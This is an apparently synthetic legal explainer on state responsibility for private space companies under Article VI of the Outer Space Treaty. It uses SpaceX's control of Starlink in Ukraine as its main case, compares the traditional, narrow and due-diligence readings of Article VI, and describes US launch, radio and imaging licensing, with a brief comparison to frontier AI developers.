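# State responsibility for private space companies under the Outer Space Treaty, the Starlink precedent, and its lessons for frontier AI developers

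## Background: the treaty, the network and the ordinary rule on private conduct

The law of state responsibility determines when a state must answer to other states for breaching international law. Most cases concern soldiers, officials and courts, and a state does not ordinarily answer for what private companies do. Outer space is an exception because, since 1967, the Outer Space Treaty has made states internationally responsible for private companies' space activities and required states to authorize and supervise them.

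The war in Ukraine has made that exception important in practice. Since 2022 Ukraine's armed forces have relied on Starlink, the satellite internet network of the American company SpaceX, and SpaceX can slow or refuse the service by changing its software. The war therefore raises the question of which state, if any, is responsible for a private company's conduct when the company's technology can decide a battle.

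A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. It is natural to compare these developers with SpaceX because they too are a few private firms whose products armed forces want, and because no treaty makes a state responsible for them as the Outer Space Treaty does for space companies.

### The Outer Space Treaty

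The Outer Space Treaty is based largely on a declaration that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1963. The Assembly reached agreement on the treaty in 1966, the American, British and Soviet governments opened it for signature in January 1967, and it entered into force that October, according to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' summary, *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*. It had 116 parties on 1 January 2025, according to the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025). Latvia and Malaysia joined later that year, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States*, bringing the total to 118.

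The treaty was meant to keep space open to every state and to keep some kinds of military competition out of it. No state may claim territory in space or put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. Article IV also reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies exclusively for peaceful purposes, but that restriction does not extend to orbits around the Earth, so a communications satellite does not breach the article merely by carrying an army's traffic. Article III requires states to conduct their space activities in accordance with international law, including the UN Charter.

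Under Article VI, states bear "international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or "non-governmental entities", such as private companies, carry them out. Private activities also require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party to the Treaty". The treaty does not define "national activities" or provide a test for identifying the appropriate state, and lawyers still disagree about the article's scope.

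### Starlink and Starshield

Starlink consists of thousands of satellites in low orbit, a set of ground stations, and the dishes that customers buy, called terminals. A terminal exchanges radio signals with a satellite overhead, which relays the traffic, directly or through other satellites, to a ground station connected to the internet. Each satellite crosses the sky in minutes, so a terminal has to keep switching from one to the next, which requires its current location.

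This last requirement gives SpaceX such fine control. The terminal works out its position by GPS and reports its coordinates and speed to SpaceX's servers in near-real time, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk reportedly throttled Starlink for Ukraine's drones*, a consumer-technology article that draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. With that information, SpaceX can refuse service by writing a rule, without altering a satellite or sending anyone to the front.

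SpaceX can refuse service to any terminal inside a chosen area, a practice called geofencing. Each terminal belongs to an account, so the company can also suspend an account or admit only terminals on an approved list. Speed may be another criterion. In an account repeated by Tom's Guide, Michael Kofman, a military analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described a restriction on Ukraine's military service that throttled terminals moving faster than 99 miles per hour, a limit that would affect fast drones but not trucks.

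All of these rules are blunt, which matters in war. A geofence affects every terminal in the area, whichever army holds it. A list of approved accounts helps only if the company knows who has the dish. A speed limit cannot distinguish a drone attacking a target from one intercepting an incoming attack, and the Journal reported that the restriction affected both. Somebody therefore has to choose whom to risk harming by mistake, and SpaceX carries out that choice on Starlink, whoever makes it.

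Starshield is SpaceX's satellite service for government and military users. In Ukraine it runs over the Starlink satellites. In practice, the two services differ there mainly in who the customer is and who may give orders about the service. Who may give orders is disputed. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has claimed that the US government controls Starshield, while the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has denied issuing any directive to restrict it. Under the ordinary rules of state responsibility, much depends on which of them is right.

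### When private conduct counts as the state's own

No general treaty sets out those ordinary rules. They are mostly custom, meaning law that develops from what states do and accept as binding. The standard statement of the rules is *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Governments were still debating two decades later whether to turn the articles into a treaty, according to the textbook chapter *State Responsibility*, but lawyers and courts use them as a guide to the custom.

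Under Article 2 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations under international law. Attribution means that the law treats the conduct as the state's own, whether or not the conduct was lawful. A decision to cut off a satellite terminal could be attributable to a government without breaching any obligation, if the government owed nobody a duty to keep the terminal connected. In much of the public argument about Starlink, people conflate the two conditions.

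The International Law Commission observed that a state could, in theory, be responsible for the conduct of everyone linked to it by nationality, residence or incorporation. The United States would then be responsible for the conduct of every American company. International law avoids this approach, both to limit responsibility to conduct that involves the state as an organization and to recognize that people and companies act on their own account. The starting point is therefore that private conduct "is not as such attributable to the State". Four of the Articles set out most of the exceptions.

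Article 4 covers the state's organs, which include ministries, legislatures, courts, provinces and officials of any rank acting in an official capacity. Their acts are attributable to the state even when they are commercial. A defence ministry that buys satellite service acts as the state, and so does an agency that refuses an export licence. The Commission adds, in a footnote about trade disputes, that informal guidance from officials to private firms is itself attributable to the state. If an official presses a company to drop a customer, the pressure is an act of the state even if the company's compliance is not.

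Article 5 extends the rule to bodies outside the government, including private companies, that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The Commission's examples include security firms that guard prisoners and a railway company with police powers. The state is responsible for the railway's policing of its passengers but not for its ticket sales. The category is narrow because the law must specifically delegate public authority, not merely permit an activity as part of general regulation. An ordinary licence to operate satellites does not seem to qualify, because it allows a business to operate without delegating any governmental power.

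For a company like SpaceX, the harder cases fall under Article 8, which covers private persons who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of these three links is enough, but it must relate to the specific conduct complained of. In the leading case, *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice considered whether the United States was responsible for the acts of the contras, rebels it had subsidized and supported. The Court held the United States responsible for its own support but declined to attribute the contras' abuses to it in general, because that would have required proof that it had "effective control" over the operations in which the abuses occurred.

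In 1999, the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set out a rival test in *Tadić*. It held that "overall control" of an armed group could suffice if the state provided more than money and equipment and also helped plan and supervise military operations. The International Law Commission played down the conflict between the tests, pointing out that the tribunal was trying an individual and deciding which rules of war applied, whereas the Court was deciding whether a state was responsible. Evidence of dependence alone does not easily meet either test, because a government may be a company's best customer and control its licences without having directed a given decision.

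Even state ownership of a company is not enough by itself to make the company's conduct an act of the state. International law treats companies as separate from their owners except where the company is a mere device for fraud or evasion. In one case, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal did not attribute a state-owned oil company's seizure of property to Iran because nobody proved that the state had used its ownership to direct the seizure. Tribunals did attribute companies' conduct to the state where there was evidence that it had used its control to achieve a particular result. These cases usually depend on who told whom to do what, which governments and contractors seldom make public.

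A state can also become responsible for private conduct after the event, under Article 11, if it acknowledges and adopts the conduct as its own. The standard example is the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. The militants who took the building were not, at first, acting for Iran. Ayatollah Khomeini then approved the occupation and announced that it would continue, and the International Court of Justice held that this turned it into an act of the Iranian state. Praise alone is not enough, because the adoption has to be clear and unequivocal, and in the Commission's view states often express approval without assuming any responsibility. A minister who applauds a company for connecting an army, or for disconnecting one, has probably not adopted the company's conduct as the state's own.

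Under these general rules, a refusal of service that SpaceX makes purely on its own judgement is not attributed to the United States, but Article 8 makes it an act of the United States if a US official ordered it.

### Responsibility, liability and due diligence

A state that is responsible for a wrongful act must stop it and make reparation. Reparation can be an apology rather than money, as the space lawyer Stephan Hobe notes in his part of Cesari, Hobe and Mosteshar's *Responsibility in Space Law*. The injured state does not have to prove that the other state intended harm, or that any damage occurred, unless the particular obligation requires it. The responsible state cannot defend the act by arguing that its own law allowed it. An American statute or licence could make a company's conduct lawful in the United States without settling whether the United States had breached international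 law.

Due diligence is a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by others. When private conduct is not attributable to a state, this duty is the main basis for holding the state responsible in connection with it, and the breach is the state's own failure to act. After members of an international boundary commission were murdered on Greek territory in 1923, a commission of jurists advised the League of Nations that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected reasonable measures to prevent it and to pursue the criminals. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), Albania was responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and gave no warning. In the Tehran embassy case, Iran was already in breach for failing to protect the embassy before Khomeini's approval made the occupation Iran's own act.

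A state that took reasonable steps has complied with this kind of duty, however bad the outcome. The duty applies only where a prior rule required the state to prevent the harm in question, and what counts as reasonable depends on that rule. The International Law Commission deliberately set no general standard.

In space law, liability is a duty to pay for damage, and it can arise even when nobody has broken the law. The Commission left such duties out of its Articles, which deal only with wrongful acts. Under Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty, a state that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it is liable for damage that the object causes to another party. Pedrazzi (2008), in *Outer Space, Liability for Damage*, notes that the article does not explicitly require fault or a wrongful act. If a piece of a commercial rocket falls through a warehouse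 roof abroad, the launching state may owe compensation even if it licensed the launch with care and the company followed every condition.

A state is responsible for a company's decision to cut off service only if the cut-off breached a duty and there is a reason to treat the decision as the state's. Under a due diligence rule, the question is instead what the government knew and what it could reasonably have done. Liability under Article VII would require damage "by" the space object, and it is far from obvious that a satellite causes damage in that sense when it stops relaying a signal.

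States can agree to depart from the general rules of attribution. Under Article 55 of the International Law Commission's Articles, a special rule of international law prevails over the general rules where it conflicts with them or where states evidently meant it to replace them. The Commission also recognized that a state may specifically undertake to accept responsibility for people who would otherwise fall outside the Articles. Pedrazzi reports that, on the prevailing reading, Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty is a special rule of this kind. If that is correct, a state injured by a private company's space activity does not need to show that an official ordered the activity.

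## What Article VI says and how far a state answers for a private company

Article VI is a single paragraph of 129 words. Jack Wright Nelson, a law professor, goes through it sentence by sentence in *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) and thinks lawyers can reasonably defend two opposite readings of it. Most of the disagreement is about how the first two sentences relate to each other.

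### The three sentences

In the first sentence of Article VI, states accept "international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether "governmental agencies" or "non-governmental entities" carry them out. They also accept responsibility "for assuring that national activities are carried out in conformity" with the treaty. The first commitment appears to settle whose activities a state answers for, and the second requires the state to keep those activities within the treaty's rules. Because Article III requires space activities to comply with international law in general, the second commitment extends well beyond the treaty's short list of prohibitions.

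The second sentence of Article VI covers only private activities, which "require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". A state can break this duty by letting a company operate without permission or by failing to supervise it, even if the company harms nobody. *The Origins of Authorisation* (von der Dunk, 2011) lists several candidates for the appropriate state, including the state that launched the satellite, the state most closely involved in the activity and the state from whose territory the company mainly runs it. The United States is clearly the appropriate state for SpaceX, an American company that launches from American soil.

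The third sentence makes both an international organization and those of its members that are parties to the treaty responsible for the organization's compliance. It has no bearing on SpaceX, although it caused more argument in 1966 than the rest of the article. According to a United Nations summary record, the Soviet delegation refused to add anything to it.

### From a Soviet ban to a Soviet text

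Article VI grew out of a dispute about whether private companies should be in space. On 6 June 1962 the Soviet Union became the first state to submit a draft declaration of principles to the UN. *The USSR and the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space* (Kolosov, 1997) recounts that one Soviet proposal would have allowed only states to carry out space activities. The United States wanted to leave room for private enterprise, although it expected little private activity soon. Its first step towards commercial satellites was a government-driven monopoly, the Comsat Corporation.

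The two governments needed each other's agreement. The committee that drafted both the declaration and the treaty had 28 member states and decided by consensus (van Eijk, 2025, *The exclusive making of space law*). The two governments settled on what von der Dunk calls "private activity but public responsibility". Companies could go into space, but a state would always have to answer for them. The General Assembly adopted this compromise on 13 December 1963 as Principle 5 of its Declaration of Legal Principles. Principle 5 contained almost every word of what became Article VI.

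In June 1966 the Soviet Union and the United States submitted draft treaties a day apart. The American draft dealt only with the Moon and other celestial bodies and had no equivalent of Article VI. According to a 1967 account by two NASA lawyers, Paul Dembling and Daniel Arons, which Nelson quotes, the American delegate readily accepted the Soviet article and asked only to replace "nongovernmental bodies corporate" with "nongovernmental entities". The Soviet delegate agreed, and debate on the first two sentences ended there. A working group accepted the text on 1 August, according to the United Nations (1966) record.

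The treaty did change one phrase from the 1963 text, assigning the duty to authorize and supervise to "the appropriate State Party" instead of "the State concerned". Von der Dunk takes the earlier phrase to have pointed back fairly clearly to the state that bore responsibility. The new phrase left it unclear whether the supervising state had to be the responsible state.

The delegates therefore left little evidence of what they thought the first sentence meant. The Soviet view is clearer from a monograph by Kolosov and Gennady Zhukov, which Nelson quotes at length. They wrote that letting private companies operate in space is a country's internal affair, but that responsibility for what happens there "rests entirely with the state". The monograph is good evidence of what Moscow wanted from the bargain, but weaker evidence of what Washington thought it had conceded, because Kolosov and Zhukov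 were explaining their own side's text.

### The traditional reading

On the traditional reading of Article VI, a state is as responsible for private space activity as for its own, even if no official knew about it. The text is not quite that plain, although Gutzman, writing about neutrality, treats it as if it were. Bin Cheng, the space lawyer whose version most others follow, had to argue for this reading, and *Interpretation as Creation* (Stotler, 2025) reconstructs his argument.

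Cheng relied heavily on the "and" in the middle of Article VI's first sentence, which joins responsibility for the activities themselves to a duty to ensure that private parties comply. Treaties often impose this second duty, and it normally demands only due diligence. If the drafters had wanted no more than that, they would not have needed the first clause. Cheng concluded that the first clause must add direct responsibility for what companies do, and he called the result "almost revolutionary".

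He also argued that if "national activities" meant only what a state does itself or through companies it directs, Article VI would merely repeat the ordinary rules of attribution, and interpreters usually avoid a reading that leaves a provision with no effect. The bargain of 1963 supports him too, because a mere promise to supervise would have given the Soviet Union little in exchange for giving up its ban. Stotler notes the irony that the Soviet Union, which had no private companies, thereby turned America's space companies into something like government enterprises, at least for the purposes of responsibility.

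Under the traditional reading, lawyers still need a test for which private activities are "national". Some use nationality, so that a state is responsible for its citizens and companies. Others would hold the state that launched a satellite responsible for everything done with it, so that responsibility matches liability. One difficulty with the launch test, which von der Dunk points out, is that a company can buy a satellite already in orbit, and the company's home state, which took no part in the launch, would not be responsible for how the company used it.

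Cheng preferred a test of jurisdiction, a state's legal power to regulate the activity. A state has that power over activities on its territory, its nationals and space objects on its registry. The test is appealing because it holds a state responsible only for what it could lawfully have controlled. Several states may have jurisdiction at once, in which case Cheng would give priority to the one with the strongest claim to regulate.

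Later practice gives this reading some support. The Moon Agreement of 1979 repeats Article VI and then refers to private entities under a state's "jurisdiction", though few states have joined it. In 2013 the General Assembly recommended that national space laws cover nearly everything within a state's jurisdiction. Canada's law on remote-sensing satellites can apply to Canadians anywhere in the world, and New Zealand requires licences for some launches abroad. Stotler takes this as a sign that Cheng's reading has prevailed.

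The licensing laws are weaker evidence than they seem. Article VI's second sentence requires states to authorize private activities whichever reading of the first sentence is right, so a broad licensing law shows whom a state thinks it must supervise, not whether it accepts each licensee's conduct as its own.

### The narrow reading

Curtis Schmeichel, a Canadian diplomat who has led his country's delegation to the UN's legal subcommittee on space, published the main challenge to Cheng in 2010. He objected partly on method, because he found that writers on Article VI rarely said how they were interpreting it. He worked through the steps in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which interpreters start with the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and the treaty's purpose, and use drafting records as a supplement.

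He concluded that "national activities" means "activities of the nation". Article II of the Outer Space Treaty prohibits "national appropriation", which he takes to refer to acts of states. Article IX distinguishes between activities planned by a state and those planned by its "nationals", which suggests to him that the drafters could mention nationals when they meant them. Supporters of the nationality test also cite Article IX, because it treats the activities of a state's nationals as something the state must look after. Article IX therefore does not seem to settle the question.

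Schmeichel adds that a short treaty of general principles is unlikely to depart dramatically from international law. He argues that if states had knowingly agreed to answer for everything their companies did in space, they would probably have discussed it more in 1966. He reads the "non-governmental entities" in the first sentence of Article VI as companies whose conduct the ordinary rules attribute to the state, such as a contractor flying a mission on a government's instructions.

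The narrow reading can be defended against the charge of redundancy, because treaties of principle often restate existing law. Article III of this treaty does so when it states that international law applies in space. The narrow reading is less convincing on the history. Stotler thinks Schmeichel keeps closer to the Vienna Convention than Cheng does, but observes that Schmeichel leaves out the earlier impasse between Washington and Moscow. This omission matters because the silence of 1966 is not very surprising if the two sides had already done their bargaining by 1963. The Convention also does not bar interpreters from considering such history.

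Steven Bartz, a lawyer in private practice in Dallas, takes the argument further in a 2025 article. He emphasizes that the word "national" appears in the first sentence of Article VI but not in the second. He infers that the duty to assure conformity with the treaty covers only national activities, while purely private activities need only authorization and supervision. His law firm, Greenberg Traurig, wrote in a notice, *Reframe*, that the proposal "drastically narrows" state responsibility. Bartz builds on the separate category of private "non-national activities" in a sequel, *In the Heavens as It Is on Earth* (2026).

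That argument relies heavily on the absence of the word "national". Nelson gives an example of the drafters' loose wording. Article VI refers to "international organizations" and Article XIII to "international intergovernmental organizations", and he sees no difference in meaning. The omission of "national" also dates from the 1963 Declaration, so it is hard to treat it as a careful choice by the treaty's drafters three years later.

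Some arguments for the narrow reading are about policy. Robison argues in *Changing Responsibility for a Changing Environment* that tests based on jurisdiction are poorly suited to multinational space companies, and that a state should answer for conduct it controls. Fear of responsibility may also make governments slow to approve new kinds of mission. Stotler reads a 2016 speech by Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, as hinting at this. These are reasons states might want a narrower rule, but they are little evidence of what states agreed to in 1967.

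### The due diligence reading

On another reading, Article VI imposes a duty of due diligence, which a state breaches only if it fails to take reasonable steps to ensure its companies comply with the treaty. Capurso (2024) takes this view in a doctoral thesis, *Private Space Activities*, relying on the article's text, its negotiating history and analogies with other rules.

The wording gives some support to the view that Article VI requires only reasonable care. "Assuring", "authorization" and "supervision" all describe things a government can do well or badly. This reading also avoids Bartz's result, because it can apply the duty to purely private activities. The obvious difficulty is the "and" that Cheng points to, which joins the opening clause on responsibility to the clause on assuring conformity. If the whole article requires only reasonable care, the first clause adds nothing to the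 second.

In Cesari and colleagues, Sa'id Mosteshar avoids the difficulty by separating the duties to bear international responsibility, to assure conformity, and to authorize and supervise. He also attributes the acts of private entities to the state. On that view, due diligence is part of what Article VI requires, but a state that has been diligent can still be responsible. This seems the most natural reading of the text, although the drafting record is too thin to rule out the others.

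All of these readings place responsibility only on states. Ruhaeni (2020), in *Direct International Responsibility of Non-Governmental Entities in The Utilization of Outer Space*, argues that companies should bear responsibility directly, as individuals do for international crimes. This would require changing the law, since Article VI places no responsibility on companies.

### The loophole and the case for convergence

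The most serious objection to the narrow reading is that it opens a loophole. If states need to assure only that activities attributable to them conform to the treaty, purely private activities may not have to conform at all. Nelson cites a Canadian government brief that says non-state actors lead more than 70% of space activities. The treaty would then govern little more than military satellites and scientific missions. Bartz answers that his proposal keeps a state's liability for damage, so governments would still have a financial reason to regulate. That helps with collisions and falling debris, but much less with breaches that cause no damage.

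Nelson thinks the loophole is smaller than it looks, because the readings should lead to similar outcomes in practice. A state cannot lawfully authorize a company to do what the treaty forbids the state to do. Through continuing supervision, the state should notice a company that breaks the rules, and if it does not, other states can accuse it of failing to supervise. Nelson also suggests that authorizing and supervising an activity could itself make the activity attributable to the state. His example is an arms manufacturer that tests weapons on the Moon, which Article IV prohibits. If its home state licensed the test or failed to notice it, the state may well be responsible on either reading.

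The suggestion about attribution is the doubtful part. If a government knowingly licenses a weapons test, the licence is itself a wrongful act by the state. If it licenses a harmless mission and the company secretly does something else, neither the licence nor routine supervision would normally make the secret act attributable to the state under the general rules.

### Attribution needs a separate breach

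Even the broadest reading of Article VI does not make a state responsible for everything its companies do in space. A wrongful act requires both attribution to the state and a breach of its international obligations. The opening clause of Article VI provides only attribution, so the conduct must also breach some other rule. Mosteshar likewise says that the state is obliged to comply with international law and incurs responsibility by breaching it.

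A useful test is to ask whether the government could lawfully do the same thing itself. If NASA could lawfully carry paying tourists into orbit, a private company's tourist flight does not put the United States in breach, even though the traditional reading treats the flight as an American activity. A government may not test a weapon on the Moon, so a company that did so would put its state in breach. A company can behave recklessly or ruin a customer without putting its state in breach, because no rule of international law forbids states to do the same.

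A state that neglects its duties to authorize and supervise a company's activities and assure their conformity with the treaty breaches Article VI through its own omission, whether or not the company's conduct is attributed to it. An injured state may therefore have separate complaints about what the company did and what the government failed to do.

### A worked example: the disabled satellite

Suppose a Norwegian company is licensed to inspect and refuel its customers' satellites. It secretly steers its spacecraft up to a Brazilian weather satellite and bends the antenna so that the satellite stops working. No Norwegian official ordered this or knew of it, and Norway had checked the company carefully and monitored its flights. This case shows fairly clearly how the readings of Article VI differ.

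Apart from Article VI, Norway is not responsible for the company's act under general international law, because the company is not a state organ, has no governmental powers and received no instructions from Norway. Brazil would have to show that Norway knew or should have known of the plan and failed to take reasonable steps against it. Brazil probably could not show this on these facts.

On the traditional reading, the company's act is Norway's act. Brazil must still identify a rule that Norway would have broken if a government spacecraft had done the same thing. Article IX requires states to conduct their space activities with due regard for the corresponding interests of other parties, and deliberately wrecking another country's satellite is hard to reconcile with that. Brazil might also invoke the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, although it is less certain that bending an antenna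 counts as force. Norway's careful licensing does not help its defense, because the claim concerns the wrecking itself.

Under the narrow reading, the wrecking is not a Norwegian national activity, so Brazil is in roughly the same position as under general law. Its only additional argument, under the second sentence of Article VI, is that Norway authorized or supervised the company badly. Brazil could ask whether the licence required permission before approaching a foreign satellite, and whether anyone in Norway monitored where the spacecraft went. Since Norway authorized and supervised the company properly, the claim fails.

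On the due diligence reading, Norway had to take reasonable steps to make the company respect Article IX. This gives Brazil a more definite standard than supervision alone, because the steps have to be aimed at preventing breaches of the treaty, but Brazil's claim still fails if Norway took them.

If a Norwegian official had ordered the attack, it would be Norway's act under every reading. If Norway had ignored a warning, Brazil would have a claim under every reading, although under the narrow and due diligence readings the wrong would be Norway's failure to act. Nelson is therefore right that the readings converge when a government is careless or approves a prohibited activity, but they diverge when a company deceives a careful home government. In that case, the traditional reading puts the risk on the home state, and the others put it on the victim, unless the victim can recover under the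 separate rules on liability for damage.

### Is refusing service to a terminal an activity in outer space?

Article VI covers only activities "in outer space", so the first question is whether it applies when SpaceX refuses Starlink service. In a refusal, an employee in an office changes a software rule, and a dish in a field stops working. Gerhard's commentary on the article, *Artículo VI*, treats the meanings of "outer space", "in" and "activity" as separate problems. Starlink's satellites are clearly in space, so the hard problems here are the meanings of "in" and "activity".

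The employee's location cannot be decisive. As von der Dunk notes, people on Earth still conduct almost all space activities, apart from some parts of human spaceflight. A rule that excluded work done on Earth would exclude nearly everything that satellites do. Von der Dunk also assumes that a satellite operator's state is responsible under Article VI for satellite communications and their consequences.

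A state's responsibility for a private company must have a limit, though. Von der Dunk doubts that procuring a launch is an activity in outer space, and he reports criticism of a British law so broad that a bank financing a satellite might have needed a licence. Selling a Starlink dish or collecting a subscription looks more like financing a satellite than operating one.

A refusal of service falls between these cases. A rule about which terminals the satellites will serve determines which signals they relay, and it is hard to argue that running the network is a space activity but deciding whom it serves is not. On the other hand, a refusal does not change the satellites' flight, and SpaceX can get the same result by suspending a customer's account. It would be strange if responsibility depended on whether the company blocked an area or suspended every account in it, since users lose their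 connection either way.

The closest analogy may be satellite television. In 1982 the General Assembly adopted principles that make states responsible for satellite broadcasting under their jurisdiction, even though the broadcasts are meant for receivers on the ground. The resolution is not binding, and it covers activities "in the field of" broadcasting, which is wider than "in outer space". Still, it shows that governments saw responsibility for satellite services as extending beyond outer space.

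The network operator's deliberate refusal to provide service is therefore probably an activity in outer space, while an ordinary billing dispute probably is not. If the refusal qualifies, the traditional reading attributes it to the United States without proof that any American official was involved. Responsibility would still require a breach, and Article VI gives no one a right to be connected.

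### Private conduct and the making of law

The traditional reading may also affect customary international law. Durkee (2019), in *Interstitial Space Law*, argues that if a company's conduct counts as the state's for the purposes of responsibility, it may also count as the state's when lawyers work out what custom requires or how to interpret a treaty. When a company publicly claims that the law allows something and acts on the claim, Durkee takes its government's inaction as implicit acceptance of the company's rule. She calls this attributed lawmaking.

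Stotler thinks SpaceX may already have influenced in this way how much risk a careful satellite operator may take. In December 2021, China complained to the UN that Starlink satellites had come close enough to its space station to endanger the crew. On Durkee's theory, the way SpaceX flies its satellites is evidence of American practice, and China's complaint is evidence that at least one other state rejects that practice.

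A state's responsibility for a company's conduct may not mean that the conduct helps make customary law. Custom depends partly on what states believe the law to be, and a state can agree to answer for its companies without sharing their legal opinions. A government can also prevent the inference that it shares them by objecting in public. The narrow reading would remove most of the problem, since purely private conduct would no longer be attributed to the state, and Stotler counts this in its favour. The due diligence reading leaves more doubt. Nelson told a reader who favoured it, in an exchange below his post, that it did not settle whether corporate acts count as state practice.

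SpaceX makes decisions about where armies may use Starlink. If Durkee is right, and the company repeatedly claimed a legal right to refuse service in a war while the US government said nothing, other states could cite that silence as evidence of what the United States thinks the law allows.

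## How governments authorize and supervise private space activity

Article VI requires the United States to authorize and continually supervise SpaceX's activities in space, but it lets each state choose how to do so. Congress has given three agencies power over particular parts of private space activity, but has never put one agency in charge of all of it. A Starlink satellite has to meet the requirements of at least two of the three.

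### Launch and re-entry

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial rocket launches. Any company needs a licence to launch from American territory, and an American company needs one to launch from anywhere. Before granting a licence, FAA officials review the danger to people and property, the effects on the environment, and whether the launch would harm national security or foreign policy. They also review the payload (the cargo), but not the aspects that other agencies already regulate, so they have little to examine on a Starlink satellite.

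Licensed companies must report accidents to the FAA, which can inspect their operations, fine them, or suspend their licences. In February 2023 the FAA proposed a $175,000 penalty against SpaceX for allegedly failing to submit collision data before a Starlink launch in August 2022.

This supervision ends soon after the rocket releases its satellites. Only craft built to return intact, such as SpaceX's Dragon capsule, need a re-entry licence. A Starlink satellite burns up in the atmosphere at the end of its life, so another agency oversees its disposal.

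### Radio signals and debris

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates the private use of radio in the United States. A satellite needs an FCC licence to communicate by radio, as nearly every satellite does. The FCC has therefore become the closest thing the United States has to a regulator of satellites in orbit, although its main job is preventing interference between radio users.

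The FCC's *Authorization and Order* (2026), issued on 9 January, sets the terms for the second generation of Starlink satellites. SpaceX had asked to operate 29,988 of them. The FCC allowed 15,000 and put off a decision on the rest. Officials considered whether the signals would interfere with other users, where the satellites would orbit, and how the satellites already launched had performed.

Every six months SpaceX must report how many close approaches its satellites had with other objects, how many led to an avoiding manoeuvre, and whether the collision avoidance system ever failed. It must also list satellites that can no longer steer and estimate how long each will stay in orbit. If those remaining lifetimes add up to more than 100 years, SpaceX may not launch any more of the satellites until the FCC approves a new plan for dealing with debris. Twenty-one such satellites that each needed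 five years to fall would exceed that limit. SpaceX must also stop a transmission immediately if a federal agency documents harmful interference from it. For other breaches the FCC can impose fines or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

SpaceX writes the six-monthly reports itself, so this is a modest form of supervision. In *Authorization of Space Activities*, a short collection by Aoki, Jah and Hobe, Moriba Jah, a specialist in tracking objects in orbit, writes that governments authorize well enough but that none can continually supervise. By this he means watching critically and leaving no activity unsupervised. He would refuse authorization to any company that does not give its government the data needed to supervise it. Article VI does not say that supervision must be this close, so a state that relies on reports is not necessarily in breach, but it will learn of some problems only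 when the company tells it.

The FCC has since moved a little in Jah's direction. On 22 July 2026 it replaced its Part 25 satellite rules with a new Part 100. The FCC (2026) promised a "licensing assembly line" and clear criteria for deciding when an application serves the public interest. It also required operators to share data on space situational awareness, roughly where their satellites are and where they are heading. The vote was unanimous, although leaders on space policy in the House of Representatives had asked for a delay, according to Aerospace America. SpaceQ's *FCC overhauls orbital licensing with new Part 100 framework* reports that licences will now last 20 years. Longer licences give officials fewer occasions to reconsider an operator, so supervision depends more on the data operators share between reviews.

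### Earth imaging

The Commerce Department licenses private satellites that take images of the Earth. Its officials mainly ask whether a satellite would produce images that customers cannot already buy elsewhere. They impose the most conditions on systems with new capabilities, and during a national security crisis they can order some licensees to limit what they photograph or sell. The department can fine a company that disobeys or ask a court to halt its operations.

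A satellite that only relays internet traffic takes no images, so it needs no imaging licence. The government's power to limit imaging is still a useful comparison because it shows that American law can use an operator's ordinary licence to subject a private satellite service to government orders in wartime.

### What a company does in orbit

Much of what companies now plan to do in space falls outside all three agencies' powers. The Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026) acknowledges this for manufacturing and computing in orbit, satellite servicing, private space stations and work on the Moon. A company that wants to refuel satellites needs a launch licence and a radio licence, but no agency has clear authority to decide whether the company may approach a particular satellite, or to supervise the approach.

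For years the FAA tried to cover the gap with its payload review. If no other agency licenses a payload, Congress allows the FAA to stop a launch that would jeopardize a US foreign policy interest. FAA officials reasoned that an unsupervised mission might do so by putting the country in breach of Article VI. In *US Regulators May Not Prevent Private Space Activity*, the space lawyer Laura Montgomery (2018) describes how unevenly they applied this reasoning. In 1999 they withheld approval from INTRASPACE, which wanted to fly a nuclear-powered space tug, because they could find no agency that would supervise it in orbit. In 2014 they encouraged Bigelow Aerospace to keep investing in a lunar habitat but gave no firm approval.

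Two years later the FAA approved Moon Express's planned lunar lander. Officials argued that they could hold the company to the statements in its application and that this amounted to continuing supervision. That interpretation seems generous, because the FAA's leverage comes mainly from its control over the launch and largely ends after liftoff.

### Does Article VI forbid unlicensed missions?

Montgomery argues that the FAA had no right to block a mission on the basis of Article VI because the article is not self-executing, meaning that courts and agencies cannot apply it directly. Under American law, such a provision binds the United States internationally but gives an agency no power over private companies until Congress passes a law to implement it. She reads the statement that private activities "shall require authorization" as referring to later action, and says it leaves Congress to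 choose which activities to regulate, which agency should do it and on what terms. She also relies on the testimony of the treaty's chief negotiator and on what happened after ratification. If she is right, a company may go ahead with any mission that no statute restricts.

Michael Listner, another space lawyer, attacked this argument in SpaceNews. He pointed out that "shall" creates a duty, that the Constitution makes ratified treaties part of the supreme law of the land, and that the United States has licensed private space activity for more than thirty years. He regards operating in space as a privilege that the government grants, not a right.

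His constitutional point does not refute Montgomery's argument, because Montgomery accepts that treaties are supreme law. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a treaty can bind the United States without being enforceable in its courts. The licensing record also gives him little support, because agencies issue those licences under statutes. The FAA's own argument seems to be a stronger objection to Montgomery's position. The foreign policy clause is in a statute, and officials could reasonably think that breaching a treaty harms foreign policy whether or not the treaty is self-executing.

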